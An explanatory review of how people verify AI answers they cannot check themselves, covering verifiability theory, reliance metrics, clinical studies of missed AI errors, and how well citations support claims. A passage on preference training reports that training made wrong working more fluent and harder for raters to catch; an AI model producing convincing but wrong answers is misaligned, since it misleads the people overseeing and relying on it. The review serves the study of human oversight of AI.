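# Verification tools for AI answers that non-experts cannot check

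## What makes an AI answer hard to check?

People ask AI systems about drug doses, tax positions, contract clauses and company valuations, and often they could not have worked out the answer themselves. The *checker* is the person who must decide whether to accept, correct or reject the answer. A *non-expert* is a checker who could not have produced or fully judged the answer alone. This includes professionals outside their own specialty, such as a surgeon asking about kidney drugs. *Verification aids* are tools and procedures that help a checker find and correct errors, such as a link to the evidence or a second AI system that looks for mistakes.

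Suppose a junior doctor asks an AI system which blood thinner to give an 82-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat and weak kidneys. The answer is fluent, names a drug and a dose, and cites two trials and a guideline. Nothing in it looks wrong, and the doctor has to decide whether to sign the prescription.

Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, divides the work of verifying an AI answer into three checks. The *source check* confirms that each reference exists and contains what the answer attributes to it. The *reading check* confirms that the system interpreted the sources properly, including their limits, the patients they left out and any conflicting findings. The *conclusion check* confirms that the recommendation follows from the evidence as a whole and suits the particular patient.

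The source check takes minutes and requires almost no medical knowledge, so the patient's daughter could do it by following the links. The reading check takes longer and needs someone who knows what to look for. A trial of the drug may have excluded people with kidneys as weak as this patient's, and if the answer omits that fact, the doctor has no sentence to dispute. To find the omission, she has to know that kidney function matters for this drug and then read the trial's methods. The conclusion check has no clear stopping point, because the trial that would change the decision may be one the system never cited, and the patient's falls, her other medicines and the alternative drugs all affect the choice. Ashoo points out that every citation can be genuine and every statement defensible while the final recommendation is wrong. To rule that out, the doctor would have to work out the treatment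 herself, and Ashoo asks why she would then use the AI at all.

Checking an answer's conclusion takes more expertise, as well as more time, than checking its sources. A busy specialist only needs more time, but a non-expert could spend a free afternoon checking the sources thoroughly and still be no better able to check the conclusion.

AI answers are hard to check partly because they are written in prose. Ma (2026) makes this argument about scientific papers in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, but it also applies to AI answers. An author who has thought a question through has in mind something like a graph of claims, the evidence for each, the assumptions, and the links between them. Writing turns this graph into a sequence of sentences and loses much of it. Each reader who wants to know whether the claims hold must rebuild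 the graph by finding the central claims, locating the support for each, recovering unstated assumptions, and testing whether the support is real. Ma adds that AI-written text may never have had such a structure behind it.

### When checking is cheaper than producing

The effort of writing used to help readers judge an answer. Four well-referenced paragraphs on blood thinners were decent evidence that somebody had read the trials. Ma argues that this effort worked as a rough filter, and that AI has removed much of it without making answers correspondingly easier to check. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, describes an economic model by Catalini, Hui and Wu in which human capacity to check is the scarce input. They also worry that fewer people will learn to check, because people learn by doing junior work, which AI is taking over.

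Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku may take half an hour to solve and a minute to check. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, lists sudokus as easy to check, along with formal proofs and code that has to pass a specific test. Cunningham's hard-to-check examples are medical papers, proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, and code that has to fulfil a specification. Code is in both groups because a computer can run a test in seconds, but the test covers only what somebody thought to test.

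Some AI answers are easy to check by computer even though no human can read them. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. No human could read it, but Lean has a small core program, the kernel, which tests the logic of a proof against basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code and declared full confidence in the proof the next day. There is therefore more reason to trust this proof than the doctor's four paragraphs, even though anybody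 can read those.

Without such a check, mathematical answers are harder to verify, more like medical ones. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. It warned that some results without a Lean version could contain problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen others.

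The kernel doesn't do all three jobs either. It certifies the statement in the code, but someone still has to confirm that this is the statement people care about. For example, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, but not the one in the paper.

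No proof-checking kernel exists for most treatment plans and valuations. Software can confirm that a spreadsheet adds up or that a dose is within the permitted range for a patient's kidney function, but it cannot derive from axioms that a company will grow 6% a year or that a drug's benefit to a patient will outweigh her risk of bleeding. Cunningham expects AI systems to fill the gap by checking tax returns, legal memos and infection-control plans against itemised lists. That depends on how reliable the checkers are, and Catalini et al. warn that a checker that shares the assumptions of the system it checks can reinforce that system's errors.

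### Fok and Weld's verifiability thesis

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an AI's explanation helps a person make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. The theory is meant to explain the confusing results of studies that tested many kinds of explanation on people making decisions with AI advice. Whether an explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning matters little for a single decision. Fok and Weld measure success by *complementary performance*, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

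Fok and Weld use the example of an AI that reports that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, the person can either trust the report blindly or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can trace it and catch any place where it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, such as deciding whether the points of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points share a colour. Every known general method for finding such a colouring can take exponentially long, but checking a proposed one only requires looking at each connection once.

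Small changes to the maze problem make a drawn route less useful for checking the answer. If the route crosses a wall, the person learns that this route fails, but not whether another exists. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld conjecture that a route to the recommended exit would be little help, whereas the shortest routes to all three would be enough. The person would still have to trust that each route is the shortest to its exit. The doctor's question also involves comparing options. "Give this drug" means that the drug is better than the alternatives, and references in its favour, like a route to one exit, don't show how the alternatives compare.

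Most explanations in the research literature point to the features that most influenced the AI's answer. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, the AI wrongly judges a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's delight at the special effects. The explanation is plausible because the highlighted words are positive, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and the person then either rejects the answer or has to solve the problem from scratch. Yet highlighting works well for the question of where Einstein was born, because one sentence from a trusted encyclopedia answers it.

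Fok and Weld sort 29 published experiments by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. In 24 it did not. In 21 of those, the person and the AI together failed to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In the other three they succeeded, but people given the AI's advice with a confidence score and no explanation did too. In the remaining five experiments, the explanation allowed verification and the team outperformed both of its members. The split is very clean, but it is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks because Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves after the results had been published.

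For some tasks, Fok and Weld think no explanation could let a person verify the AI's answer. Whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will default depends partly on events that aren't in the file, so two identical loan applications can end differently. Other tasks require judgements for which there is no agreed standard of correctness. Verification also depends on who is checking. Fok and Weld borrow a condition from psychological research on groups, that a member who cannot solve a problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution. A cardiologist may meet that condition for the blood-thinner question when the junior doctor does not. But they treat verifiability as a matter of degree. A drawing of 90% of the route through a maze would still save most of the work, and most verification aids are designed to give that kind of partial help.

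### Measuring reliance

Testing any of this requires a way to count mistakes. *Over-reliance* means accepting AI advice when it is wrong, which research on automation also calls automation bias. *Under-reliance* means rejecting advice when it is right. For an answer with many statements, the *detection rate* is the share of its errors that the checker finds, and a *false alarm* is a correct statement that the checker or a verification aid marks as wrong. If an answer contains five errors and the checker flags six statements, three of which are wrong, the detection rate is 60% and there are three false alarms.

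Simple acceptance rates hide something. A doctor who had already settled on the right drug, and then sees the AI agree, appears to have relied on good advice when she has relied on nothing. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer before the advice and again after it. They count only the cases where one of the two, person or AI, started out right and the other wrong, and they compute two fractions:

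- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = wrong initial answers that the person corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong initial answers that met right advice
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = right initial answers that the person kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right initial answers that met wrong advice

Suppose a doctor reviews 100 cases. In 20 of them, she starts out wrong and the AI is right. She switches to the AI's answer in 12 of those, so her RAIR is 0.6. In another 10, she starts out right and the AI is wrong. She keeps her answer in 7 of those, so her RSR is 0.7. Neither number means much alone, because someone who always accepts the AI's answer has a RAIR of 1 but an RSR of 0, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse.

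Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When the AI's advice came with highlighted words, people took more of the good advice (RAIR rose from about 30% to 39%, a result at the edge of statistical significance). This is slightly at odds with Fok and Weld, who class such highlights as useless for verification. But the highlights did not help people resist bad advice (RSR was 72% against 69%), and the teams did not reach complementary performance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern with written explanations. Appropriate reliance rose by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations alone raised reliance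 on both correct and incorrect answers.

Both fractions require an initial answer from the person, and a patient asking about her own treatment may have none to give. Researchers also disagree about what to count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten used RAIR, nine used RSR and thirteen used over-reliance rates. Fok and Weld object to grading reliance by outcomes at all. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, deferring to the AI is sensible, and it seems perverse to call it over-reliance the one time the AI is wrong. They would ask which party was more likely to be right, given what the person knew. Their objection is a good one when the AI is far more accurate than the person checking it, but weaker when that person skipped an easy check.

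### How a checker's judgement trains the model

A checker's mistake can affect later answers, because developers train models on human judgements. In the standard method, a model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the one they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to fit a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. If answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person would prefer A is 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), and the developer fits the reward model so that these probabilities match the choices people made. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the original model answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the original model towards answers that earn a higher score, or *reward*. The truth of an answer affects this process only through what the raters notice. If they prefer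 a confident but wrong recommendation to one that hedges about the patient's kidneys, the model learns to write more like the confident one.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) followed two small open models through training, including a stage of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It measured how often AI raters who had accepted a wrong answer to a school arithmetic problem without seeing the model's working changed their verdict after reading it. For one model, the rate fell from 72% before preference training to 60% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made all the working more fluent, including the working behind wrong answers, and so removed cues that had helped reveal errors. The AI raters' verdicts matched those of human raters only moderately well. In a companion study, 19 undergraduates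 judged answers to competition problems correctly 84% of the time from the answer alone and 81% of the time when they also saw the working.

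## How many AI errors do people catch unaided?

A verification aid is worth having only if people catch more errors with it than without it. Nearly all the studies of how many errors people catch unaided come from medicine, and their results vary widely. In one, junior clinicians missed more than five in six errors. In another, doctors removed four in five errors of one kind but missed most errors of another.

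The low figure comes from a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. As Ashoo describes it, the researchers had junior clinicians work through simulated patient encounters and tested whether they could spot hallucinations, which are statements an AI system has made up, in medical information written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The clinicians caught 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians caught none. They did no better when an error would have been more dangerous, which is discouraging because those cases most need careful checking. But the patients were simulated, so errors could not harm anyone, and Ashoo cautions against applying the result to experienced doctors.

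The other study took place in a working children's emergency department and used no planted errors. In *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 children who were going home either to paperwork assembled from standard templates or to a draft by an AI model running on the hospital's own computers. Of the 117 cases in the final analysis, 58 had AI drafts. The doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported additions the model had made (82%) but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27%).

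A doctor who has just examined the child can see that an unsupported addition doesn't belong, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it appears where the right expansion would. Suppose a note gives a child's oxygen level "on RA", meaning room air, and the draft expands this to rheumatoid arthritis, so that the reader still sees a medical term where one is expected. (The example is invented, but RA does have both meanings.) The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so counting edits would have suggested diligent review, even though some errors got through. Those errors seem to have been mostly minor. Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the final records, although with only 58 AI drafts, a true rate of up to about 5% could easily have produced the same result.

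### When the advice itself is wrong

A suggested diagnosis is harder for doctors to check than a discharge summary for a patient they already know, because they are still looking for the answer. In a trial run between June and August 2025 and published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could use their normal reference material and recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, but for the other half, the researchers had deliberately added errors to three of the six. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

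The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which physicians averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning when given sound AI recommendations and 73.3% when given flawed ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. Three physician graders marked the reasoning without knowing which recommendations each participant had received.

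These averages understate the errors' effect, because half of the second group's recommendations were still sound. If that group also got 90.5% right on its three sound cases, it must have got about 62% right on the three flawed ones (2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7). According to NEJM's summary of the trial, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably steeper among those who read the bad advice. Still, by this estimate, the physicians reached the right diagnosis in most of the cases with planted errors.

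Everyone in the trial had AI training and access to medical references, so it can't show that these made no difference, as Ashoo concludes. It does show that physicians were still vulnerable to bad recommendations after 20 hours of training. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from good recommendations helping the first group rather than bad ones harming the second.

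Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised 111 novice medical students, some of whom got no AI explanation. Misleading explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy compared with no explanation, so they did harm rather than just failing to help. Correct explanations gave no significant improvement, though a trial of this size can miss a modest one. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that the students were in an artificial test-taking situation, but still find the result plausible because a fluent ready-made answer may keep learners from working through the problem.

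Teng and colleagues also found that students who saw misleading explanations were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. People with little time look up the answers they feel unsure about, so these students would have looked up some right answers and left some wrong ones unchecked.

### Failing to ask and failing to recognise

In all these studies, someone with medical training had already set out the facts of the case. Members of the public have to decide for themselves what to tell the chatbot, and may get a wrong answer even if they check everything.

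In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults short descriptions of medical situations, such as a student developing a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever it normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

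When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. When people described the same scenarios in their own words, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, but fewer than 34.5% of people's final answers included one. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people who used the models.

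The models' success rate fell by roughly 26 percentage points between the direct test and the conversations, and people lost at least another 34 points between the conversations and their final answers. Much of the first loss occurred because people asked poorly. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 opening messages left out some necessary information. In 7 of those 16 conversations, the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also at fault. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot sent one to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

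The second loss is closer to a failure of checking. On average, a conversation contained 2.21 suggested conditions, of which 34.0% were right. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were right. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have scored about 34%, so people's own judgement added very little. They dropped right suggestions (under-reliance) and kept wrong ones (over-reliance) in the same conversations. Fok and Weld say that people can verify an answer only if they know enough to recognise a correct one, and most of these participants apparently didn't.

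A few participants still found ways to check the chatbot's answers. One seems to have held back a symptom on purpose and then used it to test the chatbot's suggestions. Others steered a conversation away from a mistake. But another participant went along with the answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Chatbot users were no better or worse than the control group at choosing what to do. About 43% of all participants chose correctly. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time, so there was less accuracy to lose on this question.

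Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with an AI model playing the patient. It named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than people, and it did well on different scenarios than people did.

### Why people miss errors

People could miss errors because the text is fluent, they are short of time, they see the AI's answer before forming their own, or they don't know enough to notice. Most of the studies above mix several of these causes.

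Of the reasons people miss AI errors, lack of knowledge has the best evidence. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the advice was bad, and medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than physicians did. Orson Xu, who led the study, thinks that experts test an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced people may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

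Specialists are not always so reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. The very experienced radiologists did better than the others but still got more than half of these cases wrong. Researchers cannot assign experience at random, so the experienced doctors in both studies may have differed in other ways.

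In the skin study, people, including physicians, also deferred more to the AI's suggestion when they saw it before making their own judgement. The advice was the same and only the order changed, so this comparison isolates the effect of seeing the suggestion first. The obvious remedy is to form an opinion before looking, but that takes a physician some time and is of little use to a patient who has no idea what a mark on her skin is.

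*ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) surveyed 20 emergency and trauma doctors at four German hospitals. Each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5 Thinking, two of them accurate and two making deliberately false claims with plausible explanations. The doctors said they would act on the true abstracts in 31 of 40 readings and on the false ones in 23 of 40. They gave true and false abstracts nearly identical marks for structure (3.23 and 3.20) and grammar (3.40 and 3.43), so writing quality could not help them tell the two apart.

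This doesn't show that good writing persuaded the doctors, because the researchers didn't also present the same false claims in clumsy prose. Yesil stresses that the abstracts doctors chose to act on got higher marks for structure, but those abstracts also got higher marks for accuracy, and a doctor who believes a claim may well think the text presenting it is better organised. Teng's experiment has the same problem, because an explanation gives the reader reasons as well as fluent sentences, and either could mislead.

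None of these studies varied how much time people had. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, with reference material available, so haste probably doesn't fully explain the errors they missed. It may have mattered more in the children's emergency department, but a general shortage of time wouldn't alone explain why the same doctors caught most of the unsupported additions and so few of the wrong abbreviations.

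### Newer models and rarer errors

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ date from 2024, and newer models make fewer mistakes on many health questions. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* compares 24 answers from each of five models. Clinicians found no factual errors in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers, but found them in one answer each from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, five from Qwen3.6-Max and nine from DeepSeek-V3.2. They rated every error as no more than a low risk to patients. GPT-5.4 Thinking's result is good, but a model that gets 10% of answers wrong would still have about a one in twelve chance of making no errors in 24 answers.

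Error rates depend heavily on what counts as an error and how researchers pose the question. Ashoo cites a 2026 study in which evidence supported only 60% to 65% of the output from GPT-5 and two older models in medical assessments, though an unsupported statement can still be true. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) dispute a finding that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, underestimates the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The test forced the system to choose among four options and did not let it ask the patient questions, which is not how people use a chatbot.

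In clinical paperwork, AI errors are rare per sentence but not per document. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, and judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect the patient's diagnosis or care. At these rates, three notes of 50 sentences each would contain about one serious hallucination in total.

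Hospital doctors at Stanford tested a tool built on Gemini 2.5 Pro that drafts summaries of patients' stays. They gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. They thought about 88% of the drafts had no potential for harm. These figures include only the errors the doctors noticed. If they missed hallucinations as often as the junior clinicians did, the true hallucination rate would be closer to 13% than 2%.

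A better model doesn't remove the difficulties that Bean and colleagues found. It may ask better questions, but it can't know about a symptom that nobody has mentioned. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the researchers answer the objection that their models were out of date by citing studies of newer versions used for patient triage, which suggest that the same problems remain.

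Errors may be harder to catch when they are rarer. None of the experiments above tested this by varying how often the AI was wrong, and in most of them it was wrong far more often than a good current model would be. A run of correct answers builds trust, which is why Dratsch and colleagues began with ten of them. The errors that remain as models improve may also be less conspicuous, more like the wrong abbreviations than the unsupported additions. Checking also becomes tedious. If 1.47% of sentences contain hallucinations and a checker catches 15.8% of those, the checker reads about 430 sentences for each one caught. But a single false statement may stand out more when everything around it is true, because it is more likely to contradict something.

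As AI errors become rarer, people will probably accept fewer wrong answers overall, even if they catch a smaller share of the errors. If an AI is wrong half the time and people catch half of its errors, they accept a wrong answer in 25% of cases. If it is wrong 5% of the time and they catch none of its errors, that falls to 5%. Similarly, if the skin study's figures for laypeople are percentage points and hold at other error rates, the explanations do more good than harm once the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21 ÷ (13 + 21)), even though they make people worse at resisting its mistakes.

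False alarms, however, become a bigger problem when errors are rare. The German doctors declined to act on the false abstracts in 17 of 40 readings, and on the true ones in 9 of 40. When half the abstracts are false, most of the rejected ones are false too. But suppose the doctors read 1,000 abstracts, of which only 50 are false, and reject them at the same rates. They would turn down about 21 false abstracts and 214 true ones, so more than nine in ten rejections would be mistakes. Telling people to be more sceptical would make them reject more of both. When an AI is usually right, checkers need help distinguishing its few false statements from the true ones.

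## Do citations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones?

Citations are the most familiar verification aid, and they help somewhat. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had physicians judge the sources behind answers from CORA, the team's own AI system for questions about skin disease. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found at least one citation supportive, and on 65.8% of the others.

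Those percentages come from 192 questions and imply 24 wrong answers, 11 of which had a citation that seemed to support them. A reader who distrusted every answer without such a citation would have caught the other 13 errors (54%), but would also have distrusted 25 correct answers. This is much better than guessing, but it misses nearly half of the errors.

### From question to cited answer

Most medical AI tools that cite sources use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a collection of documents before the model writes its answer. For the questions the physicians saw, CORA's collection was 72 European dermatology guidelines and a standard textbook, cut into passages. A program called an embedding model turns the question and each passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual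 measure of the match between a question q and a passage d is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, (q · d) ÷ (|q| |d|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when the texts have nothing in common.

CORA fetches the 50 closest passages, and a language model checks whether they contain enough to answer the question. If they don't, the model identifies what is missing, rewrites the search and tries again, for up to three rounds. Another program then re-ranks all the passages found and passes the ten best to the model that writes the answer. That model has instructions to use only those passages and to list the ones it used, which become the citations.

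Retrieval can improve an answer even if nobody reads the sources. On multiple-choice questions, it raised the accuracy of Gemma 3, the weakest of five models, from 76.9% to 85.5%, though GPT-5 improved only from 92.7% to 93.0%. The gains were larger on case reports published after the models' training (37.5% to 60.2% for Gemma 3, 77.1% to 80.5% for GPT-5). These figures cover only the questions for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, fewer than half of the total.

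The process can fail at several points. The answer to the junior doctor's question about a blood thinner for an 82-year-old with weak kidneys might cite nothing for its dose, or cite a trial that doesn't exist, which is mostly a problem when a model writes references from memory. ScienceAlert describes an audit in which no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list in 25 attempts. However, the chatbots dated from February 2025 and the researchers had designed the questions to provoke errors, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The trial might also be real but not address the dose, or support the dose but be out of date. Or the answer might combine two sound trials, one showing that the drug works in people over 80 and another showing that a reduced dose is safe with weak kidneys, into a recommendation that neither trial tested.

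Ashoo notes that there is little direct evidence on whether physicians catch errors of that last kind, where every individual citation is accurate.

### What physicians did with CORA's citations

Chanda and colleagues recruited 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed the original answer. Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers, wrote CORA's answers.

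Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and overturned 23 right ones, and 37 of the 46 improved. The authors then computed the RAIR and RSR of Schemmer and colleagues, which depended heavily on how the physician had rated the citations:

| Physician's view of the citations | Wrong answers corrected after right advice (RAIR) | Right answers kept despite wrong advice (RSR) |
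|---|---|---|
| At least one seemed supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None seemed supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians saw a citation that seemed to support CORA's advice, they were far more likely to accept good advice and far less likely to resist bad advice. They gave up a wrong answer 77% of the time and a right answer 65% of the time (15 of 23), so in these cases CORA's correctness made little difference to whether they changed their answer.

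Of the 23 overturned answers, 17 followed wrong advice. In the other six cases, CORA must have agreed with the physician's right answer, so the changes were probably slips or second thoughts.

Switching to CORA's answer may still have been reasonable. When exactly one party was right, it was CORA in 121 of 144 cases (84%) where a citation seemed supportive, and in 50 of 75 where none did. From these counts, a physician who always copied CORA's answer would have scored about 87.5%, compared with the 82.6% that the physicians scored with its help. Fok and Weld have this situation in mind when they object to grading reliance by outcomes. The physicians would have scored higher by deferring more, but they did badly at catching CORA's errors when a citation seemed supportive.

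The 34.8% figure is based on 23 decisions and has a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53%. The interval for the 92.0% figure is 79% to 100%, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Its cause is also uncertain, because the researchers did not randomise the quality of the citations. They asked physicians to rate support separately from whether they believed the answer, but a physician already persuaded by the answer may well have read its sources generously, in which case the persuasion would have influenced the rating. The study also can't show how much of the 11.8-point gain came from the citations, because nobody saw CORA's answers without them and nobody got a second try without CORA. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle more of this, pairing right and wrong answers with sources that support them, merely match the topic, or contradict them.

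It is unclear how well these results apply to non-experts, because the participants were dermatology physicians answering dermatology questions, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. The software also highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage, which is help that most readers lack. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians failed to distinguish a source about the right disease and the right drug from one that establishes the answer. A patient would presumably find that harder. Chanda and colleagues also cite earlier work in which citations raised non-experts' stated trust in AI answers even when the citations were random. Stated trust is weaker evidence than a changed decision, but the content of random citations can't have justified the added trust.

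### How often the source supports the claim

If nearly all citations supported the claims beside them, readers could reasonably skip most of the checking. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, developed SourceCheckup, an automated test of whether citations support claims. It uses GPT-4 to split an answer into statements and compare each one with every cited page. A statement counts as supported if at least one page backs it. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. In the journal version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025), between 50% and 90% of the answers from seven models contained something their sources did not support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

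Newer models mostly quote real text, but the quotation often supports only part of the claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with sections of four clinical guidelines, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The share of fully supported claims was 75.6% for GPT-5.4 and 78.3% for GPT-5 mini, the highest of any model. Quotations that contradicted the claim were extremely rare.

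Most often, the fault was that the claim included a detail missing from the quotation. In one example, Claude Opus 5 advised telling a pregnant woman about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks, to lower her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation confirmed the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12-week start. Less often, models turned a weaker recommendation into a stronger one, or applied advice for one group of patients to everyone. A reader who finds most of a claim in the quotation may easily believe the rest.

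Most of the details missing from the quotations were in the guidelines, however. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Opus 5 had usually read the evidence but quoted too little of it. This seems fixable, and a prompt asking for quotations that covered every point did improve most models' results. But the researchers had written the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines contained the answers. They also stress that a claim with full support can still be wrong if the guideline is wrong.

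Citations support claims less well when the questions are harder. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) put unsolved biomedical research questions to three models and examined 4,649 citations of real papers. An AI judge found that 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% did not support it. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it probably missed some support in the full papers.

The 2026 GPT-5 study that Ashoo cites, *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues), tested assessments of clinical trials, not cited answers to patients. Models assessed 97 trials for risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort the results. GPT-5 matched human reviewers on every overall verdict once the researchers reduced the verdicts to two categories. But GPT-5 also judged whether the trial reports supported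 its judgements, and it rated only 64.3% of them as supported on average. It saw just five passages per judgement, and support rose as the researchers supplied more, so some of the shortfall reflects the search. Even so, the study shows that a model can reach the right verdict for reasons that a reader can't find in the source.

*Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations for Anterior Cruciate Ligament* found better results for Gemini, with 23 of its 25 citations on knee injuries properly supporting its statements. People also cite sources that don't support their claims. *Med-V1* (2026) used a small AI model to compare statements in clinical guidelines with the articles they cited, and the model classed only 54.2% of the citations as strongly or partly supportive. Human reviewers then confirmed 32 cases in which the cited article contradicted the guideline. Experts still produced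 more supported claims than GPT-4o or GPT-5.

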